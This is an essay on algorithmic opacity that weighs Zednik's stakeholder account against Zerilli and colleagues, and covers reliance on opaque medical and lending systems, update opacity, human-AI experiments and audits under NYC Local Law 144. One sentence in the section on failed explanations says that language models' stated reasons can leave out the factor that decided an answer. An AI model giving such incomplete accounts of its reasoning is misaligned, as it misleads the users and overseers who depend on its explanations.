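Some of Zednik's cases look more like poor instructions than opacity. Suppose an applicant was born on 12 March 1985 and the employee types 12031985. A system that takes the year first will read this as the 85th day of the 19th month of the year 1203. Few people who worry about black boxes have this kind of error in mind, and a 1980s database with no machine learning could cause the same trouble. The case does count as opacity in the broad sense, since the employee could cite the date format to explain why the score came out wrong, but a label next to the input field would fix the problem.

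The bank could also replace the box with a calendar to click on, and the employee would no longer need to know the format. Likewise, if the screen displayed "high risk", the back-office employee wouldn't have to interpret 0.794. What people in these roles need to know therefore depends partly on how the bank designs its forms and screens. If a better screen makes some piece of knowledge unnecessary, the role didn't strictly require it.

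Applicants have no task for opacity to hinder. An applicant only fills in a form and waits, which she can do without knowing anything about the system. Zednik reasonably considers her legal rights instead, but whether opacity hinders her then depends on what those rights are.

Zednik also allows that someone else can have the knowledge on the applicant's behalf. Some systems may rely on features so strange that only experts with sophisticated tools can explain them. Zednik suggests that society may then have to rely on something like expert testimony in court to protect the rights of people who can't learn the relevant facts themselves. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the premise that every stakeholder must have the knowledge that goes with their role. If an expert can protect her rights, the applicant needs access to a trustworthy expert more than an explanation.

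The examiner's case avoids most of these problems. Regulators have an official task that a label on the form won't help them with, and other people rely on them to know. Zednik's conclusion is therefore best supported for examiners and much less well supported for the employee at the counter.

### People with the same role and different needs

In a footnote, Zednik grants that two people in the same role may need different explanations because of their training or preferences, but he sets these differences aside. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, think we should start with what people know and, separately, what they need, rather than with their roles. Knowledge can be formal (from study), instrumental (from practice) or personal (from experience), and it can concern machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider social setting. Needs range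 from broad goals to specific tasks in interpreting a model. They applied this scheme to 58 papers on interpretable machine learning and found gaps in the research.

Two applicants at the bank show why the separation is useful. One teaches statistics and could easily read the formula. The other has never seen a logarithm but knows six people from her home country whom the same bank has refused. They have the same role, but the statistician has formal knowledge, while the other applicant has personal knowledge that would make her suspicious of a letter about income. Either might want to get the loan or to challenge the bank. The figure of £30,030 is the right answer for an applicant who wants to borrow, but it is misleading for one who wants to know whether the bank treated her fairly. The conflict between the two columns of the table can therefore arise within a single role, and even for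 one person who wants both.

Suresh and colleagues divide the stakeholders more finely than Zednik does, rather than refuting him. Even if needs vary within a role, different people still lack different knowledge. But it is harder to claim that opacity prevents *every* kind of stakeholder from performing their role, because some applicants will have what they need and others won't.

Some stakeholders also want incompatible things. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand too well. In the example, an applicant who knows the threshold and earns £25,000 has to overstate her income by only £5,030. They also imagine a military system that helps a commander recognise a target. The system's opacity certainly hinders the target, a decision-subject who would like to know how to avoid recognition, but the commander will not see that as a defect.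 Because transparency for one person can create a problem for another, Zednik's claim that "Where opacity is the problem, transparency is the solution" can't hold in general. Tomsett and colleagues expect the system's owners, who have their own interests, to decide how much each role may see.

Other people have no assigned role. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, discuss people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. Their examples include Hollywood writers who went on strike over the threat to their jobs, and volunteer moderators who closed more than 8,000 Reddit forums to the public to protest the company's data deals with AI firms. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and interpreted the interviews using a three-rung ladder they built from earlier work on civic participation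 and AI ethics. On this ladder, people must be informed before they can consent, and must consent before they can have any real say.

On this view, people are informed when they have enough information and understanding to decide whether to take part. Opacity could stop people without a role from making that decision, and Zednik's argument leaves this out because it starts from designated roles. A charity for migrants that suspects the bank of discrimination is in a similar position. It has not applied for a loan, and nobody has appointed it to inspect the system, so it becomes an examiner only if the bank or a court gives it access.

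Some of these people's questions, however, are not about opacity. A moderator who asks whether Reddit sold her posts is asking about a contract, and she could learn everything about it without being able to explain any of the resulting model's outputs. Ajmani and colleagues also ask whether everyone is a stakeholder when a system is open to the public. If so, the claim that opacity affects stakeholders other than creators is very easy to establish but of little use in deciding whom to help.

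### Whether the reply hits its target

Zednik changed his criticism of Zerilli and colleagues between the two drafts. In the March 2019 footnote, he cited them as commentators who "deny that opacity is a significant obstacle". In July, he wrote that they deny that opacity "prevents stakeholders other than creators from fulfilling their roles". The abstract of Zednik's article in *Philosophy & Technology* also refers to letting stakeholders "perform their roles", a phrase missing from the July abstract.

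The March version is closer to what Zerilli and colleagues wrote, since they call themselves sceptical of concerns over opacity. The July version is more precise but harder to find in their paper. They say a deep network is equally opaque to its operator and its developer, and they don't single out developers as the only people opacity hinders. More importantly, they say nobody can appeal a decision without knowing the bases on which it was made, and they call transparency a "crucial prerequisite of democratic governance" for that reason. Someone who believes this can't also believe that not knowing the reasons never hinders a decision-subject. They also warn that an explanation may suit one audience and be useless to another.

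Much of the disagreement comes from using "transparency" in two senses. When Zerilli and colleagues doubt that more transparency is needed, they usually mean access to what they call the "innards" of a system. When Zednik says that everyone needs transparency, he includes any knowledge that helps a person explain what the system does, even the correct format for a date. The claim that most people don't need to know the internal workings is compatible with Zednik's view that most people need some other knowledge of the system. Zednik's example of a suitable explanation for an applicant is that a low income may lead to a refusal, and Zerilli and colleagues would accept that explanation too.

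The later work *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) treats the two papers as compatible and sets out to extend both. It describes Zerilli and colleagues as saying what kind of explanation people should get, and Zednik as matching explanation techniques to the demands of six kinds of stakeholder.

Some disagreement remains after the translation, mostly about examiners. Zednik says in the conclusion that examiners ask how-questions, which one can only answer by looking inside the system. Zerilli and colleagues are wary of looking inside. They list draft GDPR guidance from a group of European data protection authorities among the documents that they think aim at the innards of systems. The guidance said that a complex mathematical explanation was not generally relevant, but that companies should provide one where experts needed it to verify how a decision process works. This distinguishes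 between audiences, as Zednik recommends. Zerilli and colleagues argue that technical detail confuses people, but that argument doesn't apply to these experts, who would have asked for it. They could still say that performance-based audits make the detail unnecessary, though that depends on how well such audits work.

The other remaining issue is which true reason to give to whom. Zerilli and colleagues list several styles of explanation and prefer two, but they don't say who should get which. In the loan example, both preferred styles are available, and one conceals the discrimination. Asking who will read an explanation, and what they will use it for, would add to their account without requiring them to give up anything important.

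Zednik could have raised a stronger objection to them by applying the point about diversity to their comparison with people. Hill takes them to claim that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. If transparency is always transparency to someone, the result of that comparison may differ from person to person. An applicant may learn about as much from a loan officer's reasons as from a machine's. The officer's manager, who has worked with her for ten years, may understand her much better than any network. A regulator may find the network easier to examine than the officer, because she can rerun it with the applicant's birthplace changed.

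Zednik doesn't discuss human decision-makers in this way, and so leaves the charge of a double standard unanswered. If a loan officer refused the applicant because she was born abroad but sincerely gave her income as the reason, the examiner would again have to compare many decisions to find the pattern. Zerilli and colleagues could therefore argue that a regulator who demands records of the system's decisions should also demand records of the officer's.

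## Whether opacity keeps users from relying on a system well

For the back-office colleague, deciding whether to follow a score from the bank's system is harder than entering a date of birth in the right format. She gets a score of 0.794 for an applicant who, going by the file, she thinks will repay. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, describe reliance as appropriate when a person who is wrong follows a system that is right, or a person who is right ignores a system that is wrong. But nobody tells the colleague which of these situations she is in.

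To see how much she would have to know, suppose that out of 100 applications she would judge 80 correctly by herself and the system would judge 85.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague right | 70 | 10 |
| Colleague wrong | 15 | 5 |

She can get 85 right by following the system every time, without understanding anything about it. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she can expect 82 or 83. To beat 85, she has to pick the right side in more than 15 of the 25 disagreements, and if she always picked the right side she would get 95. Opacity hinders her in this task if knowing more about the system would help her pick the right side more often.

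### When a good record is enough

Medicine has good examples of relying on something without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Surgeons have sometimes done great harm by acting on a theory. They thought that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from coming back, so they performed radical mastectomies until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. When people know little about the causes, a careful test of whether something works is better evidence than a plausible explanation of why it should.

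According to one argument, a doctor may follow an accurate opaque system because it works, just as she may prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works. If she insists on a simpler system that makes more mistakes, her patients are harmed. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them may be a "lethal prejudice".

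The argument requires that someone has tested the system for the task at hand. In a well-known case, a neural network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking was correct because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, but a doctor who sent an asthmatic home because of the low score could kill him. Defenders of opaque systems reply that the hospital should use the network only to predict deaths under normal care, which it does well. That is sensible, and the hospital could add an on-screen label explaining what the score means. But somebody has to notice the pattern before writing the label, and a figure for overall accuracy does not reveal it.

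Durán and Formanek turned the appeal to good results into a theory called computational reliabilism, which they developed for computer simulations. Under this theory, a person is justified in believing something if a reliable process produced the belief, even if the person cannot follow the process. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to an imagined system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. In their view, doctors are justified in believing that a dose is right because dose-AI usually gets doses right.

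Durán and Jongsma take over four grounds for calling a system reliable:

- Developers have checked its calculations against known solutions and its outputs against experimental data.
- Its results do not depend on some arbitrary feature of the model.
- It has a history of successes and failures that people can examine.
- Experts in the field have judged it sound.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations do not solve the problem they are meant to solve. Suppose a second program draws a heatmap to show how a skin-cancer classifier reached its diagnosis. The doctor now has to trust the second program, which may be as opaque to her as the first. A heatmap therefore can't be the ultimate basis for trust, but it may still be useful, because people can test it by changing the image and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Durán and Jongsma themselves accept transparency as a further reason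 to think a system is reliable.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) holds that reliability requires sound scientific practice and acceptance by a competent community as well as technical performance. The example is a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 out of 1. When they retrained it with randomly shuffled labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had apparently found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in judging a man to be a criminal by his face. Researchers can produce high accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

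So even a leading defender of reliabilism does not think that a track record is enough. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to use, because a doctor on a ward cannot investigate how a research community arrived at its opinion and has to take someone's word for it. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, replies that people do this all the time. They leave their homes because a meteorologist predicts a hurricane, though they couldn't follow the reasoning. For Ross, transparency mainly serves to show that a system deserves trust, and opaque systems may be acceptable if something else can show it. But the comparison fits a patient better than a doctor, who is also an expert and may already have reached a different conclusion.

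### Averages and the patient at hand

Suppose a specialist recommends one treatment and the system recommends another. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that the specialist can't question the system as she would a colleague, so it is unclear how far she should change her mind. Under computational reliabilism, it seems she should defer to whichever of the two is more reliable. Hatherley objects that which is more reliable can depend on which patients one counts.

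For example, suppose a doctor diagnoses 85% of her patients correctly and a system diagnoses 90% correctly. Of every 1,000 patients, 100 have a rare blood disorder. The system correctly diagnoses 837 of the other 900 (93%) but only 63 of these 100, while the doctor correctly diagnoses 85% of each group. If she goes by the overall figures, she will defer to the system when they disagree about a patient with the disorder, and this will usually be a mistake.

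A separate track record for the disorder would help, and the hospital could publish one without anyone looking inside the system. But the doctor may also need to consider the patient's age, medical history and other illnesses. The more of these she takes into account, the fewer similar earlier patients there are to go by, and there may be none with this patient's exact combination.

Ferrario and colleagues make a similar point about teams of people and AI systems. We can calculate a team's performance only after learning the right answers, so the calculation doesn't show a doctor what to do before she knows the diagnosis. Good overall results can also hide bad ones for a particular group. Ferrario and colleagues still count past performance as one sign of a team's reliability, but they also want to know, for instance, whether the team stays reliable when the system changes.

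### When the system changes

Hatherley gives three examples of how a system's performance can decline even though nobody has changed it. A hospital may replace its record software, so that the same information reaches the system in a new format. Wealthier people may move into the district and bring different illnesses. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, after which many more people come in to ask about it. Developers can retrain the system on newer data in response, but this creates another difficulty.

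Suppose a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and history into a diagnostic system, gets diagnosis x and accepts it. After an update, she sees another patient who is the same in every relevant respect, and the system gives diagnosis y. Hatherley calls this problem update opacity. It arises when even experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. The doctor can't assume that the newer version is right, because extra training data sometimes makes a model less accurate, overall or for a particular group. If y is right, she may have to call the first patient back.

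An update can also make what she has learned out of date. Users find out by experience when to rely on a system, and Hatherley cites research in which updates violated their expectations and the joint performance of people and systems dropped sharply until people adjusted. The comparison with lithium fails here because lithium, though nobody fully understands it, is the same substance every time a doctor prescribes it.

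Most explanation tools describe only the current version. They might show the doctor what would have changed today's output from y to x, but not why the system gave x last month. Hatherley suggests developing explanations that compare the two versions. Developers could also send a notice with each update, or design updates to preserve as much of the old behaviour as possible. None of these is a complete solution. For example, the explanations would only approximate what had changed and would give a busy doctor one more thing to read.

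Human experts also change their minds without warning. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, unexplained changes in the advice on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. Hatherley argues that update opacity can be a problem wherever it occurs, but that a colleague can at least explain a change in her advice when asked.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe three ways a user can end up in this position. There may be no usable record of the change, the record may be in documentation that a doctor has no time to read during an emergency, or she may read it and find it too technical to use. They also include changes outside the model. If the bank keeps the same network but lowers its high-risk threshold from 0.7 to 0.6, the colleague will see more applicants labelled high risk, and she may think that borrowers have become less reliable.

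Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds under which developers would notify a user only when a change is large enough to affect how that person should rely on the system. Announcing every change would overload users. Choosing the thresholds will be difficult, since a change that has little effect on average may matter a great deal to patients with one disorder.

Still, after an update, a doctor may mainly need to know which kinds of patient the system now diagnoses differently. A hospital could find this out by running the old and new versions on last year's patients, and then tell her. She could then be careful with those kinds of patient, even without knowing why the diagnoses differ.

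### Experiments on seeing more of the model

An explanation might provide evidence about the particular case, which averages do not. If a doctor learns that the system based its diagnosis on a shadow in an X-ray, and she knows that the shadow is an old surgical scar, she has a reason to ignore the diagnosis however good the system usually is. This is probably the best argument that opacity hinders users, but it assumes that they can recognise a bad reason when an explanation reveals it.

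Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and some people saw its formula while others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose flats for which both versions of the model gave essentially the same predictions, so they could compare the effects of presentation.

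People who saw the two-fact formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary flats, even though participants would on average have done better by copying it. The researchers also invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

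Participants who saw the formula probably overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the formula took up their attention. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants read a note pointing out that the flat was unusual, and among them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

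These participants were not property experts, and a bad guess had no consequences for them. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from an ordinary model in three cases and from a deliberately biased one in three others. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to see heatmaps as well.

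| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The model's heatmaps highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low-density bones, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The heatmaps recovered only about 2.3 points of the lost accuracy. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have done slight harm or been quite useful.

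Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, and measured the difference by Hedges' g:

g = (average of the combination − average of the better one alone) / standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. The average g was −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07. In terms of the bank example, the colleague and the system together usually got fewer than 85 right. Vaccaro and colleagues found gains when people were better than the AI alone, and losses when the AI was better. Giving people explanations did not lead to better results than the better one achieved alone.

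Part of the reason may be that participants had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same results. The typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 tasks, and it never told participants whether they had been right. When people had explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse with the system than the better of the two did alone (g = −0.31, from 148 results). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30, from 24 results), although the interval included zero. No study had deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. But the pattern makes sense, since a person can learn from feedback which of a system's reasons tend to go with mistakes.

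### What has changed with newer systems

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI that classify cases or predict numbers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI, and used AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. The October 2026 version pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). Although AI has improved greatly, people still don't seem to be good at knowing when to follow it.

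Explanations look more useful in the newer studies, where people improved more over what they could do alone when the AI gave one. This finding is exploratory, because studies with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways. It also doesn't show that people became better at spotting the AI's mistakes. If an explanation persuaded the bank's colleague to follow the system every time, she would go from 80 correct decisions to 85 without learning when to ignore it.

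The medical evidence is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced those predictions. The second increase was not statistically significant. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) reports that explanations of wrong predictions helped people without medical training understand radiology reports. In some tasks that both the person and the AI had got wrong, people switched to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation. The explanations may have helped by making people reconsider the report rather than by showing them how the AI worked.

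The user's task also gets harder as the system improves. Suppose the bank's system improves until it gets 97 of the 100 applications right. The colleague still gets 80 right, including two that the system gets wrong. They now disagree on 21 applications, and the system is right about 19 of them. She has to choose correctly on at least 20 of the 21 to do better than she would by always following the system. Unless she can identify the two exceptions almost perfectly, she would do better to ignore her own judgment, and an explanation that makes her slightly more sceptical in general will probably make her results worse.

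### Why a failed explanation does not make opacity harmless

Attempts to remove opacity often fail to help users, but this doesn't show that opacity does them little harm, because many of these experiments may not have removed it. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, a clinician needed to know whether the model was diagnosing pneumonia from the patient's age. The heatmap showed her that bones had influenced the prediction. If she didn't realise that bone density is a sign of age, the model was as opaque to her in that respect as before.

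The biased model gives some reason to think that opacity did harm. A clinician who knew about its bias could have ignored the model and diagnosed about 73% of cases correctly, instead of losing 11 percentage points of accuracy. The University of Michigan quotes Jabbour as saying that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. Some explanations contain little information. Hatherley cites a study in which explanation tools gave intuitively reassuring results even for untrained networks. The reasons language models give for an answer can also leave out the factor that decided it.

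The experiments with flats are better evidence for the sceptic. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw the two-fact formula had learned enough from it to predict the model's outputs, but still relied on the model no better. When a note drew attention to the strange flat, people who could see the formula did about as well as people who couldn't. Noticing something odd about the flat did help. This suggests that a user can understand how a model works without knowing when to distrust it, at least if she is an amateur and the model is a simple sum.

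A study like Jabbour's with two more groups would be useful. One group would be trained until they could correctly say what the biased model relied on. The other would only be warned that the model diagnosed pneumonia too often in people over 80. If both groups avoided the mistakes equally well, that would suggest that users need to know a system's weaknesses but not what causes them. Zerilli and colleagues could welcome that result, since an auditor can discover such a weakness by comparing diagnoses with outcomes. Zednik could welcome it too, because clinicians without the warning would have lacked knowledge they needed for their job.

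### Whether judgment can take the place of explanations

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* argues that experienced people can use a system responsibly without being able to see how it works. Its main examples are military. An operator can get to know a system, including the conditions in which it is likely to fail, much as an animal handler can tell from small signs what a dog is about to do. Good judgment also includes recognizing when not to act on a correct output. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier who is bathing, and a commander may still decide not to attack. Durán and Jongsma make a similar point about medicine. If a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is at risk of a dangerous infection, two doctors may both believe the prediction, but one may give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms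 because of the side effects.

The paper treats judgment as a limited resource that people use up and recover. It advises against using an opaque system by default, but says a commander should consider one if she would otherwise have more decisions than she can make well and neither a more predictable system nor a colleague can take over some of the work. Even then, she might let it intercept missiles but not choose other targets.

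The paper names several limits of this approach. Few users know much about both the technology and their own field. Tiredness and inexperience weaken judgment. Some people lack the honesty or courage to admit when something is beyond their ability, and their superiors should keep such systems away from them. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

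A more serious difficulty with the commander's case is that she turns to the opaque system when she is close to exhausting her judgment, which is when she is least able to notice its mistakes. The paper argues that she should recognise her limits early and decide in advance what the system may do. That would help, but it relies on people being good at telling when their judgment is failing, and the paper offers no experimental evidence that they are.

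Getting to know a system also takes time, and the system has to stay much the same. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw only a handful of predictions, so their results do not show what someone could learn in a year on the same ward. But an update may make that year's experience misleading, and people learn little from experience if they never find out whether the system was right. A radiologist may find out within days whether a patient had pneumonia. At the bank, a loan can take years to go bad, and the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so an employee who works with the system for a decade will hear about many of its wrong approvals but hardly any of its wrong refusals.

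## Whether opacity keeps regulators and auditors from checking a system

The bank's staff may never learn how many good borrowers the system turned away, but a regulator has ways to find out. She can demand records from several banks, rerun old applications, or make a bank lend to a few of the people it would normally refuse. She may also want to know whether the system harms people, what causes the harm, who is at fault, or how the system will behave in untested conditions. Inputs and outputs are enough to answer some of these questions but not others.

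### Whether any system is wholly inscrutable

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. An examiner can study a system's design, including its goals, the alternatives its makers rejected and the tests they ran. She can also study its behaviour by comparing its inputs with its outputs and with what happens to people afterwards.

Kroll mainly argues that whoever decided the system was good enough to use must have had reasons. In aviation, engineers write down properties that must always hold, such as that a control surface moves whenever the pilot operates the control. They then have to convince sceptical experts that the aircraft has these properties. Kroll thinks we can ask the same of a bank. If the bank can't say why it believes its system works, Kroll would call that malpractice rather than a mystery of technology. If outsiders can't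 see the bank's reasons, it is because the bank has the power to withhold them.

The claim that no system is *wholly* inscrutable is almost certainly true, but a regulator may still be unable to learn something important about a system. Kroll admits that design records rarely reach the people who need them for a review, and that studying a system's behaviour isn't guaranteed to reveal its mechanism. Kroll also says that using a system nobody understands is a choice. That is true, but knowing that a bank chose a network with a million weights doesn't help a regulator understand the network.

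One of Kroll's own examples shows how opacity can make a system harder to check. A credit model might learn that well-dressed people repay their loans more often. Kroll says reviewers should reject the model because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, but they first have to discover that it relies on clothes. This is easy if the application has a field for clothing, but much harder if the model judges clothes from a photograph.

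### Finding that a system does harm

An examiner can often detect harm without looking inside the system, for example by submitting two applications that differ only in birthplace and comparing the results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. This access lets auditors test the system itself rather than rely on a description of it, and it works with any type of model.

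Ordinary records are sometimes enough to check a system. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* discusses nH Predict, which the American insurer UnitedHealth used to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after an illness or injury. A US Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the system went live. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten appealed denials were overturned, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed.

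People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so these figures don't show that nine in ten of all denials were wrong. They are still a good reason to have doctors review a random sample of denials, which wouldn't require seeing any software. The company had the figures all along, but regulators didn't, because nobody required the company to disclose them.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have them independently audited every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tools. The audit compares outcomes by race and gender, so it can be done without understanding how the tools work internally.

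Few employers have published audits or notices. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that of 391 employers checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find as of November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States, had a public audit.

The other employers may not have broken the law. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers have broad discretion to judge whether theirs do. If a company's website shows no audit, an outsider can't tell whether the company uses no such tool, thinks the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring the law. Many employers also don't record applicants' race and gender. Without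 that information, an auditor couldn't make the comparison even with all of the tool's code.

The New York State Comptroller later examined the city's enforcement of the law and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's department had found one. In a newsletter republished by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller explained that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department handled complaints inconsistently and rarely looked for violations on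 its own initiative. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

Secrecy hindered oversight in New York, because inspectors can't check a tool they don't know about. But the missing data and weak enforcement would have caused trouble even if the tools had been simple. Complexity seems to have played little part, since anyone can check whether an employer has posted an audit without knowing how a neural network works.

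### The reasons companies give for secrecy

Companies that keep their systems secret usually say that people would otherwise game them or competitors would copy them. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) think regulators should be suspicious of both reasons. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on another person's behalf but has different interests and knows things the other person can't check, as when a mechanic recommends an expensive repair. Cofone and Strandburg compare the public to the customer and the makers and users of decision systems to the mechanic. They include private lenders and employers because these firms have legal duties to the public, such as the duty not to discriminate.

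A lender may save money by using a crude system whose mistakes mostly harm other people. It then has a reason to hide how crude the system is. It can hardly admit this, so it will probably say instead that disclosure would help applicants game the system or reveal trade secrets. These concerns are sometimes genuine, so a regulator needs a way to tell when they are.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure leads to serious gaming only under four conditions. The system must rely on an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. People must be able to change the disclosed factor. Changing it must be worth the effort, and it must not make them more deserving. Suppose a charity wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it requires ten hours of volunteering a week for five years, it can safely publish the rule, because hardly anyone would do all that just to get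 the job. A rule that requires ten hours in total would be easy to game, but it would also be a poor test of devotion.

There are exceptions. If the police identify gang members by watching who enters a certain building, their method may be very accurate until the gang hears about it and moves.

The case for trade secrets is that developers need time to recover their investment before rivals copy their work. Cofone and Strandburg find this argument weak for many decision systems. A government that commissions a system has already paid for its development. A lender may owe its advantage to repayment records that it collects anyway. And a system that makes many mistakes contains little worth copying. Secrecy may also last unusually long for decision systems. A rival can buy most products and take them apart, but to study a lender's system it would have to gather decisions scattered among thousands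 of applicants.

Even when these worries are justified, they are mainly reasons to keep information from applicants and competitors, not from a regulator bound by confidentiality. She could inspect the system at the bank's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear plants, or analyse it through an interface that doesn't let her copy it. Cofone and Strandburg warn that such go-betweens can have their own interests and recommend paying attention to who funds them, a concern that applies in New York, where employers hire the auditors.

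### How a lender's mistakes can trigger disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg propose a rule that companies must always disclose how decisions are distributed across social groups, along with an "error profile" that gives the rate of each kind of mistake, overall and for each group. They call a decision positive if it benefits the person it is about, and false if it is wrong from society's point of view. Refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it is therefore a false negative.

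One of their examples is a lender that refuses many good borrowers in order to avoid a few defaults. Suppose such a lender offers student loans and receives 1,000 applications, with these invented results:

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 580 (true positives) | 270 (false negatives) |
| Would default | 20 (false positives) | 130 (true negatives) |

The lender refuses 270 of the 850 students who would repay, or 32%. It approves 20 of the 150 who would default, or 13%. There could be a good or a bad reason for the difference between these error rates.

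Suppose the lender earns £500 from a loan that a student repays and loses £4,500 on a default. If a student's probability of default is p, lending is profitable on average when

(1 − p) × 500 > p × 4,500

which means when p is below 10%. But a student loan also benefits the student and the wider economy. If that benefit is worth £1,000 for each repaid loan, the 500 becomes 1,500 and lending is worthwhile for any p below 25%. (This ignores the harm that a default does to the student.) The lender will refuse everyone with a risk between 10% and 25%, even though lending to them would do more good than harm.

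Under the proposal, the lender would first publish its error profile. The regulator would notice the asymmetry and ask the lender to justify it. If the lender had no good answer, it would have to disclose more, such as its training data and what it had built the system to predict. The regulator might then learn that the lender had considered only its own losses. The lender could give the regulator more sensitive details, such as the code, in confidence. Its fear that applicants would game the system would be fairly credible here, because its low rate of false positives suggests that it tries to avoid bad loans. But many of the 270 students could use the information to correct a mistake.

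The lender can't observe the figure of 270, since it never lent to those students. Cofone and Strandburg reply that the lender can estimate its errors from test data or by reviewing some cases more carefully, and that a lender with no estimate should arouse suspicion. But a more careful review only produces another prediction. Lending to a random tenth of the refused students would be more convincing. On average, 27 of these 40 would repay and 13 would default, which would cost the lender £45,000. A regulator might reasonably demand this of a large lender but not of a small one.

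Differences between groups are also hard to interpret. They can arise without a principal-agent problem, although Cofone and Strandburg consider them highly suggestive of one. Suppose that in each of two groups, half of the applicants a bank labels high-risk would default, as would a tenth of those it labels low-risk. The bank refuses everyone it labels high-risk, which is 250 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 500 of the 1,000 in group B. It therefore refuses 16% of the people in group A who would repay (125 of 800), but 36% of those in group B (250 of 700).

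The label means the same thing in both groups, but good borrowers in group B are more than twice as likely to be refused. Kroll makes this point about COMPAS, which estimates the risk of reoffending. Its unequal error rates follow mathematically from unequal arrest rates and the requirement that a score mean the same risk for everyone. The difference in refusal rates still matters to the people in group B and justifies asking the bank for an explanation. But the bank may have a good answer, so it is important that Cofone and Strandburg let companies rebut the presumption against them.

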